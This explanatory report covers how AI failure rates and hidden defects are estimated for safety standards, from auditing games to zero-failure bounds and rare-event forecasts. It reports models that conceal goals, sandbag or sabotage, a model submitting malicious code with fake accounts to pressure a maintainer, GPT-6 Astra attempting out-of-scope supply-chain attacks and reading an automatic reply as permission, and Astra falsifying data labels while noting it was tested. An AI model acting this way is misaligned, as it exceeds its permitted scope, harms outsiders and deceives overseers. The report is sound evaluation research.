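Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then gave the model to four human teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the goal. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The same people can't repeat the test because they already know the answer.

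AI auditors can repeat the hidden-goal game any number of times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both rates. A different agent, which searched broadly for any worrying behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read through the many suspicious conversations it produced.

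Audits can also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two models to sandbag, or hide their true ability in tests. They mixed these with three benign models, some of which had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to sort the five models. It classified one correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right. It would also have got two right by calling every model a sandbagger, and three by calling every model benign. Taylor and colleagues note that one team and a handful of models are too few to establish a detection rate.

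*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on an easier problem. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. A human auditor working from about 2,100 automated conversations identified all five correctly within two hours. He knew he was looking for sabotage, which an auditor of a new model would not know. The automated auditor alone surfaced only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report lost these flags among thousands of other conversations, many of which also contained odd behaviour. A developer who reads only the summary of an automated audit could therefore miss something the audit found.

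AuditBench is the largest of these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version flatters every user. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The versions differ in how they learned the behaviour and how strongly the researchers trained them not to confess it. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and only one had to be right.

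The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool uses a helper model to write many varied text fragments for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. But most of the gain came from versions that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. The hardest versions had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these, success averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

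Different searches also found different behaviours. The auditor used plain conversation to identify a model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but identified a model that gives in to users who are wrong in only 17. When it read summaries of Petri conversations, it found the first behaviour in 37 runs and the second in 41. Its overall rate was lower with Petri, at 30.9 per cent, but a developer who used both searches would miss less than one who only repeated the more successful search.

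Repeating an audit helps, up to a point. In one case the auditor found a planted scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. If that is the true rate and the runs are independent, the chance that 16 new runs find it at least once is 1 − (15/16)¹⁶, or about 64 per cent. Those runs would also produce 160 guesses, and someone who did not know what had been planted would have to work out which were right.

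If real defects were as easy to find as planted ones, auditors could also use these rates to estimate how many real defects remain. Suppose an audit finds 7 of 10 planted defects and 14 real ones. The 14 would be about 70 per cent of the real defects, so there would be about 20 in total, and 6 would remain unfound. But real defects could be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow extra training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find. Taylor and colleagues note that direct training could also make a defect harder to find than one that arises by accident.

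### Estimating what is still missing

Carmakers have a similar problem with road situations that nobody has thought of. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that under SOTIF, a standard for automated driving functions, they must assess whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown situation that leads to hazardous behaviour is small enough. They don't need a complete list of situations. This likelihood is more useful to know than the number of unknown situations, because a thousand of them may not matter if they hardly ever come up.

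There is an old way to estimate that likelihood from a record of what has already turned up. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) explains it with a zoologist on an island who notes the species of each animal she sees and wants to know the chance that the next one will be new to her. The Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953, is the number of species she has seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals she has seen. For failures, with $n$ failures on record and $f_1$ kinds that occur only once among them:

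$$P(\text{next failure is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose the office agent's log contains 200 failures, and 15 kinds of failure appear in it once. The estimate is 15/200, or 7.5 per cent. To see why this works, take each of the 200 failures in turn and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new if its kind appeared nowhere among the other 199, and this is true of exactly 15. If the failures are independent draws from the same conditions, their order carries no information, so the next failure should be new about as often. In symbols, if a failure is of kind $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

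$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that one failure is of a kind absent from the $n-1$ before it.

The 7.5 per cent is a share of failures, not of tasks. In the company from the first section, employees give the agent 200,000 tasks a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 200 failures a day. About 15 of the second day's 200 failures would be of kinds that were not in the first day's log. The estimate does not measure how serious those 15 would be, and they could be anything from misnamed folders to lost contracts.

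Ecologists also use a formula called Chao1 to estimate the number of unseen species. It adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of kinds seen, where $f_1$ is the number seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. If the log held 40 kinds of failure, 15 of them seen once and 9 seen twice, Chao1 would add 225/18, or about 12. Statisticians treat the total as a minimum, because a log of this size may contain no examples of very rare kinds.

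With 200 failures, the guaranteed precision of the Good–Turing estimate is poor. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound that holds for any mix of kinds:

$$|\text{true chance} - \text{estimate}| \le \frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$. For 200 failures and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 44 per cent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require more than 10,000 failures. The bound covers the worst case, and the usual error should be much smaller, but a standard that required a guarantee would have to use a bound like this one.

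Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied these methods to software testing. A program called a fuzzer generates random inputs, and the "species" are the different things the tested software does in response. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains why the estimate is useful even before the software fails. If no input has exposed an error yet, the first error will be a new species, so the probability that the next input exposes an error can't exceed the probability that it reveals a new species.

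A literature search found no studies that apply the Good–Turing estimate to AI failure modes. AI researchers have used it on related subjects, such as facts that occur only once in a model's training data, but applying it to failure modes would be difficult.

The estimate assumes that testers sample failures at random, but red teamers search for them deliberately. STADS assumes that the chance of hitting each species stays roughly constant during a test, and Böhme examined the bias that arises when a fuzzer learns from its results. Human testers learn faster than fuzzers. Suppose they take the 15 kinds of failure that occurred once in the log and try variations until each kind occurs again. The log then holds 215 failures and no kind seen only once, so the estimate drops from 7.5 per cent to zero, although the testers have learned nothing about the kinds they haven't found. Testers paid for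 finding new kinds of failure move on from each one as soon as they find it. If they record 40 kinds once each, the estimate is 100 per cent.

A new model version also changes the probabilities, so the old log no longer describes the current system. If the developer fixes common kinds of failure that made up 150 of the 200 failures and breaks nothing else, the remaining 50 still include 15 kinds seen once. The estimated share of failures that are of new kinds then rises to 30 per cent, even though such failures are no more frequent per task than before. A standard that limited only this share would penalise the developer for the repair.

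The estimate also depends on how finely people divide failures into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied it to pieces of language-model output. With the finest grouping, nearly every piece was its own kind, so the estimated chance of seeing a new kind stayed near 100 per cent. The same would happen with the office log if each kind were as specific as "deletes the Henderson contract", whereas the estimate would be zero if the only kind were "does something wrong". Laboratories can therefore compare their figures for unknown failures only if they use the same failure descriptions.

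A company could meet the sampling condition by freezing the model version, drawing tasks at random from real use and having reviewers classify every failure they find. If one task in 1,000 fails, finding 200 failures would mean reviewing about 200,000 tasks. At a minute per task, that would take more than 3,300 hours, so another model would do most of the reviewing, and its mistakes would affect the count.

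*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if much of the risk comes from a great many rare triggers (a heavy tail), finding enough of them may cost more than anyone can afford. Ten thousand triggers that each occur once in ten million hours would together cause a problem every thousand hours on average, and fixing any one of them would hardly change that rate.

### What a standard can require

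A clause that says "the developer shall identify all failure modes" would break the drafting rule on verifiability, because no test can confirm it. A drafter can require a search and a record of it:

The developer shall search for failure modes by systematically analysing the design and testing the complete system. It shall record the system version, the methods, the testers' access and hours, and every failure mode found. It shall also report how many defects the search detected out of those planted by people outside the test team.

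An assessor could check each sentence against documents. Ziosi and colleagues recommend something similar for the risk register, the file in which an organisation lists its risks. They say it should state the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods, and what changed between versions. That record alone would show only that people had spent time looking. The planted defects also test whether the search finds them, but a developer who chose them could pick easy ones, so the clause has outsiders choose them.

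The same clause might require developers to work through a published taxonomy, such as the AI Risk Repository or the OWASP Top 10, a list from a software-security organisation. Koessler and Schuett (2023), cited by Ziosi and colleagues, warn that taxonomies take a long time to develop and can convey a misleading sense of completeness when no empirical data support them. A team that has checked every item may stop looking for other failures. Microsoft added seven entries to its own list after a year of testing.

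Koessler and Schuett still recommend taxonomies because they reduce blind spots and give people a shared picture of the risks. A tired tester with a list will remember to try tiny text on a screen. Requiring testers to record every failure that fits no entry would partly correct the false sense of completeness, because they could then count how often the taxonomy falls short. If 30 of the last 200 failures fit no entry, even a long taxonomy needs more work.

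## What a failure probability is, and what a test without failures shows

Even a complete list of failure modes doesn't show how often any of them occurs. A failure probability is the chance of a stated event, per stated unit, under stated conditions of use, over a stated period. If one of these is missing, two people can quote different figures for the same office agent and both be right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent deletes a wanted file in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. The figure changes with each part of the definition:

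| Part changed | What the figure now counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tasks across the company in which the agent deletes a wanted file | 1 in 1,000 |
| Event | Only deletions that nobody can reverse, which are one in ten | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unit | Deletions per action, at 50 actions to a task | 1 in 50,000 |
| Conditions | Tasks in shared folders, which are a tenth of all tasks and the only ones where this happens | 1 in 100 |
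| Period | Employees who lose at least one file in a working year of 4,400 tasks | 99 in 100 |

The last row follows from the first. If each task fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $m$ tasks is $1-(1-p)^m$. This is about 2 per cent for one employee's 20 tasks a day and about 99 per cent for 4,400 tasks. The calculation also assumes that $p$ stays constant, so it no longer applies once the developer replaces the model.

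### A measured rate and its conditions

A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried one on people who had nothing to do with the test. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

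AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models do this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used 100 scenarios written by an AI model. In each, the model under test has a difficult hacking task with a named target, earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the tools, and a run lasted at most 200 turns. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 6 per cent, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first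 two figures as 29.2 and 6.3 per cent.

AISI ran each scenario five times, which makes 500 runs, and 146 of 500 is exactly 29.2 per cent. No whole number out of 500 gives 6.3 per cent, so a few of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs probably dropped out (31 of 495 would fit). With an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, a common formula for a 95 per cent interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

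This gives 25 to 33 per cent for Astra and 4 to 9 per cent for Sol. However, the formula assumes independent runs, and five runs of one scenario have a lot in common. At worst, all five would end the same way, and AISI would have only 100 independent results per model. The intervals would then widen to 21 to 39 per cent and 3 to 13 per cent. They still don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference in this test.

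The 29.2 per cent figure estimates the chance that Astra, with OpenAI's classifiers off, tries to deliver malicious code to an outsider within 200 turns of a scenario like the ones AISI's generator writes. It isn't the chance that Astra attacks someone during an ordinary day's work, because the generator's instructions included guidance on which scenarios were likely to produce the behaviour. The figure also includes attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked, so it isn't the chance of a successful attack. It might have been higher with more turns, because many runs ended while the model was still struggling with a CAPTCHA or an email account.

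No human took part in the simulation. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early tests, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs and always got the same automatic reply to use its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. Having an employee who could answer "no" would change the conditions of use and probably make them safer.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra may have behaved as it did partly because it recognised the simulation, so Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of some later comparisons.

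Other counts for Astra range from less than 0.1 per cent to more than half, depending on the event and the conditions. Some come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release:

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Event | Count |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation, September 28 report | Tries to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 29.2% of about 500 runs |
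| The ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks | Acts against an outside target | 26 of 50 runs |
| The same ten, with one line added to clarify the scope | Acts against an outside target | 4 of 49 runs |
| AISI's earlier results, in the system card | Attacks outside the scope of the task | 60 of 499 runs |
| The earlier test, with internet access more clearly forbidden | Attacks outside the scope of the task | 2 of 500 runs |
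| OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks | A monitor flags an action that users would strongly object to | 34 of 54,218 tasks |

Adding the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut the rate from about 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. With 49 runs, the true rate with the line added could be anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent.

AISI's two main counts for Astra, 12 and 29 per cent, come from about 500 runs each, and their confidence intervals are far apart (the lower one runs from about 9 to 15 per cent). AISI made its simulation more realistic after early testing, and it may have defined the event differently in the two counts. A confidence interval covers chance variation within one set-up, but not the effect of changing the set-up.

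In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol got 73 flags on the same 54,218 tasks. Astra therefore looked about twice as safe as Sol in ordinary coding but more than four times as dangerous in AISI's scenarios. Both results can be correct, so either model could be judged less likely to fail if a standard doesn't specify the event and the conditions.

### What zero failures show

Many safety tests end with no failures at all, and companies like to report them that way. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of a clean result is

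$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

A high $p$ would make a clean result surprising. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the office agent completes 3,000 test tasks without deleting a wanted file, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If GPT-5.5's clean record came from, say, 50 runs, its true failure rate could be nearly 6 per cent, close to what AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

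The rule also applies when every run succeeds. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in 12 runs out of 12. A model that fails 22 per cent of the time would still complete all 12 runs one time in 20. A set-up error also started the model further inside the network than AISI intended, so the 12 successes were on an easier test than planned.

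Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to eight published test suites. If a model really gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, a suite of 313 prompts comes out clean 73.1 per cent of the time. To bring this below 5 per cent takes just over 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification:

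| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The 73.1 per cent is the chance that a model with this failure rate passes the test, not the chance that a model that passed has this failure rate. Suppose that 10 of 100 models fail on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the other 90 never fail. About 7 of the 10 and all of the 90 will pass, so the share of bad models falls only slightly, from 10 per cent before the test to 7.5 per cent among those that pass.

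Kaur also defends the suites against critics who consider them nearly worthless. For common failures, a clean result is strong evidence. If a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200, then 520 prompts without a failure lower the chance that it has the higher rate from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers that chance only to about 44 per cent. Kaur assumed these failure rates instead of measuring them, so the analysis shows what the suites could detect, not how often current models fail.

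### From a bound to failures per day

A small bound can still allow many failures when a system does a lot of work. In the company from the first section, employees give the agent 200,000 tasks a day:

| Clean test tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 1 in 105 | 1,900 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every five days |

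The last column gives a worst case that the test doesn't rule out, and the true number could be zero. Running three million simulated tasks would be expensive but possible. At an invented price of ten cents each, they would cost $300,000.

Requiring zero failures is hard on developers, though. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would pass the three-million-task test only 5 per cent of the time. To pass nine times in ten, it would need to fail only about once in 28 million tasks. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. If the test has 17 million tasks and allows up to ten failures, a pass still shows a rate below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, but an agent's failure rate needs to be only 2.4 times lower than that limit for it to pass nine times in ten.

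Developers can also abuse a requirement for a test without failures by repeating the test until they get one. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average will complete 3,000 tasks without a failure about one time in 20, so 14 attempts give it a slightly better than even chance of at least one clean result. A standard should therefore require developers to report every attempt, and it should set in advance when a test ends. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing time, but a developer who chose the stopping point after seeing the results could stop before the next failure.

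### One in a billion

Under the rule of three, a system would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show that it meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. That would take one copy about 342,000 years, or a thousand copies running in parallel about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no method then in use could get around this for software. One proposal was to have separate teams write versions of the same program, expecting that the versions would rarely fail together. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But if 1 failure in 1,000 comes from a mistake that both teams made, they fail together at least once in 100 million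 hours, a hundred times as often. Programmers do tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing by testing that shared failures are rare enough would take about as long as testing the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from what people believe before a test and updates it with the results. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the hourly failure rate $\lambda$ and treats all values as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $s$ hours without one is

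$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\; t e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

When $s$ equals $t$, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running another year without failing. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure.

Bayesian reasoning can also shorten the test by counting earlier evidence, such as a mathematical proof about part of the code or a good record with similar products. If that evidence is worth $a$ hours of failure-free running, $a+t$ replaces $t$ in the formula. But if the test lasts 10,000 hours, the earlier evidence has to supply the other 999,990,000 hours, or 99.999 per cent of the total. The test then adds almost nothing, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any other evidence was strong enough to supply the rest.

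For more modest targets, prior evidence can save a lot of testing. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the office agent never deletes a wanted file, and otherwise expects it to do so once in 1,000 tasks. After $n$ clean tasks, the chance that it is the bad kind is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.999^n}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.999^n}$$

The chance that the agent is bad falls to 5 per cent after 747 tasks without a failure, about a quarter of the number the rule of three requires. Fewer tasks are needed only because the calculation starts from a 90 per cent chance that the agent is good. If the evidence justified only 50 per cent, the chance of a bad agent after the same 747 tasks would be 32 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a good agent never fails. If good agents fail once in 1,100 tasks, the same result lowers the chance of a bad agent only from 10 to 9.4 per cent, because both kinds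 are almost equally likely to complete 747 tasks without failing.

It's hard to say what would justify 90 per cent for an AI model. AISI's results show the risk of relying on the obvious candidate, the previous model's record. An assessor who had taken GPT-5.5's clean record as evidence about its successors would have been wrong about GPT-5.6 Sol and badly wrong about GPT-6 Astra. The developer can also argue over a prior, which no test can check quickly, so a standard that accepts one should probably have someone other than the developer choose its value.

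### When trials are related

The rule of three counts independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version well will usually handle the others too. For groups of $m$ related prompts, with a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same group, Kaur gives the standard correction:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much evidence as 880 independent prompts. The upper bound on the failure probability after a test without failures then rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 290. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the groups themselves with a beta-binomial distribution when the relation between prompts matters.

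Repeated samples of one prompt are an extreme case. OpenAI's system card includes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The original rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation clearly made a difference. By the rule of three, the remaining rate is at most about 1 in 6,700. That bound applies only to this task with this kind of warning, and another 20,000 runs of the same prompt would not bound the rate on a different task. Apollo put little weight on the low rates because Astra often noted in its reasoning that it was being tested.

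Sampling several answers to each prompt also creates two possible failure rates, one per prompt and one per answer. Kaur's example is the model card of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer. That is 1.2 per cent of prompts, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. Users receive individual answers, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful answers, the rate per answer was between 0.24 and 1.2 per cent.

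*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two quantities that a single test score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions that the test questions could have come from. The estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

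Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of failing on question $i$. With $n$ questions and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

$$\text{fixed questions: } \frac{W}{nk} \qquad\qquad \text{similar questions: } \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}$$

Here $W$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures how much repeated runs of the same question vary, and $B$ is the variance of $p_i$ between questions. Suppose a model fails 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 10 per cent of the time on the other half. Then $W$ is 0.09 and $B$ is 0.16. With 100 questions and five runs of each, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 1.3 percentage points for the fixed set and 4.2 points for the population. A thousand runs of each question would bring the standard error for the fixed set close to zero, but the one for the population would still be 4.0 points, and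 only adding questions would reduce it much further.

The same distinction matters when a test finds no failures. If AISI had seen no attacks in 500 runs of its 100 scenarios, Astra's average attack rate on those scenarios would be below about 0.6 per cent. But Astra could still attack every time in up to 3 per cent of similar scenarios, because the test would have sampled only 100 of them. Neither figure necessarily applies to an office worker's tasks, which may not resemble the test scenarios.

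### When the judge makes mistakes

In large tests, another model usually decides which runs count as failures. AISI used such judges for the Astra results and checked them against human review. Let $s$ be the share of real failures that the judge flags, $f$ the share of acceptable runs that it flags by mistake, and $p$ the true failure rate. The share of runs it flags is then

$$q = sp + f(1-p) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

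A decent judge is good enough at failure rates like Astra's and Sol's. Suppose the judge catches 95 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable runs. If it had flagged 29.2 per cent of Astra's runs, the corrected rate would also be 29.2 per cent, because the missed failures and false alarms almost cancel out. If it had flagged 6.3 per cent of Sol's runs, the corrected rate would be 4.6 per cent.

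For rare failures it isn't. Say the office agent deletes a wanted file once in 1,000 tasks, and the judge catches 90 per cent of these failures but also flags 1 per cent of acceptable tasks. In 100,000 tasks there are 100 real failures. The judge flags 90 of them and 999 acceptable tasks, so the raw rate is 1.09 per cent, about eleven times too high. The formula recovers the true rate:

$$p = \frac{0.01089-0.01}{0.90-0.01} = 0.001$$

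But this correction only works if the developer knows $f$ almost exactly. If the developer believes that the judge wrongly flags 0.9 per cent of acceptable tasks, the corrected rate is more than twice the true rate, and if the developer believes it flags 1.1 per cent, the corrected rate is negative. To measure $f$ to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 150,000 acceptable tasks by hand.

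Checking the flags takes less work. In this example, reviewers would read 1,089 flagged tasks and throw out the 999 false alarms. OpenAI's 34 flags for Astra need the same check before anyone counts them as failures. If OpenAI's monitor wrongly flagged 1 acceptable task in 3,000, about 18 of the 34 would be false alarms. So far, the monitor has assigned its highest severity level only by mistake or in tests of the monitor itself.

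Checking the judge's flags doesn't reveal the failures it misses. If the judge catches a share $s$ of all failures, a test of $n$ tasks with no confirmed flags gives an upper bound of about $3/(sn)$ instead of $3/n$. A judge that misses half of all failures therefore doubles the number of tasks needed for the same bound. Testers can estimate $s$ by planting failures, as researchers test auditors with planted defects, though real failures may again be harder to spot than planted ones.

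## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Suppose a standard allowed the office agent one unrequested deletion in a billion tasks. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion tasks without a failure to show that the agent complies, which would cost $300 million at ten cents a task. Researchers have two ways to estimate rates too low to measure by plain sampling. They can measure how close a system comes to failing on ordinary tasks and extrapolate to a larger number of tasks. Or they can alter the system so that it fails often, count the failures, and correct for the alteration.

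### Extrapolating from near-failures

A single acceptable answer to a test query doesn't show how likely the system was to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour each time the model answers it. One request to tidy a folder might lead to a deletion once in 1,000 answers, and another once in ten million. A single run of either would probably go well, even though the first request is 10,000 times more likely to lead to a deletion.

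Estimating such small probabilities by counting failures in repeated answers would be slow. But multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token (a word or part of a word) gives the exact chance that it writes a given sentence. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this method for most of their tests. For each topic, they chose one harmful sentence and calculated how likely each query was to produce it. This understates the danger because a model can reveal the same information in many wordings.

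Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that these highest values grow in a regular way with the number of queries. To extrapolate them, they first convert each elicitation probability $p_i$ to a score:

$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$$

Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with record values, shows that the largest values in many kinds of samples settle into one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above a high value $\psi$ falls exponentially as $\psi$ rises, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

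$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a<0$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Among $n$ queries, the worst should lie near the score that only 1 query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S(\psi)=1/n$ and converting the score back to a probability gives

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

The pattern is easier to see in powers of ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 requests to the office agent typically has an elicitation probability of $10^{-5}$, and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

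| Requests | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65 | 22% |

A test of 1,000 such requests would probably find no failure. Yet the line predicts that the 200,000 tasks employees give the agent in a day will include one on which it fails about one time in eight. The forecast depends heavily on a few extreme values. If the worst of 1,000 requests had an elicitation probability of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for a million requests would drop from 22 to 11 per cent.

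A company may care less about its worst request than about the chance that anything goes wrong at all. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. If each of $n$ queries gets one answer, it is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure. If each of the 200,000 daily tasks had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one deletion that day would be 86 per cent. To forecast aggregate risk for a large deployment, Jones and colleagues draw elicitation probabilities at random. They take ordinary values from the test and extreme values, which a small test would not contain, from the fitted line.

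### How the forecasts compared with the real values

For each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these as a test set and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, then compared the forecasts with the calculated values. As a baseline, they used a log-normal method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

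| Measure | Gumbel line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, share of queries above a danger threshold (1,000 test queries) | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Average error, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the real value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by more than a factor of a thousand on average. The method tends to overestimate, which is better for safety work than underestimating because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

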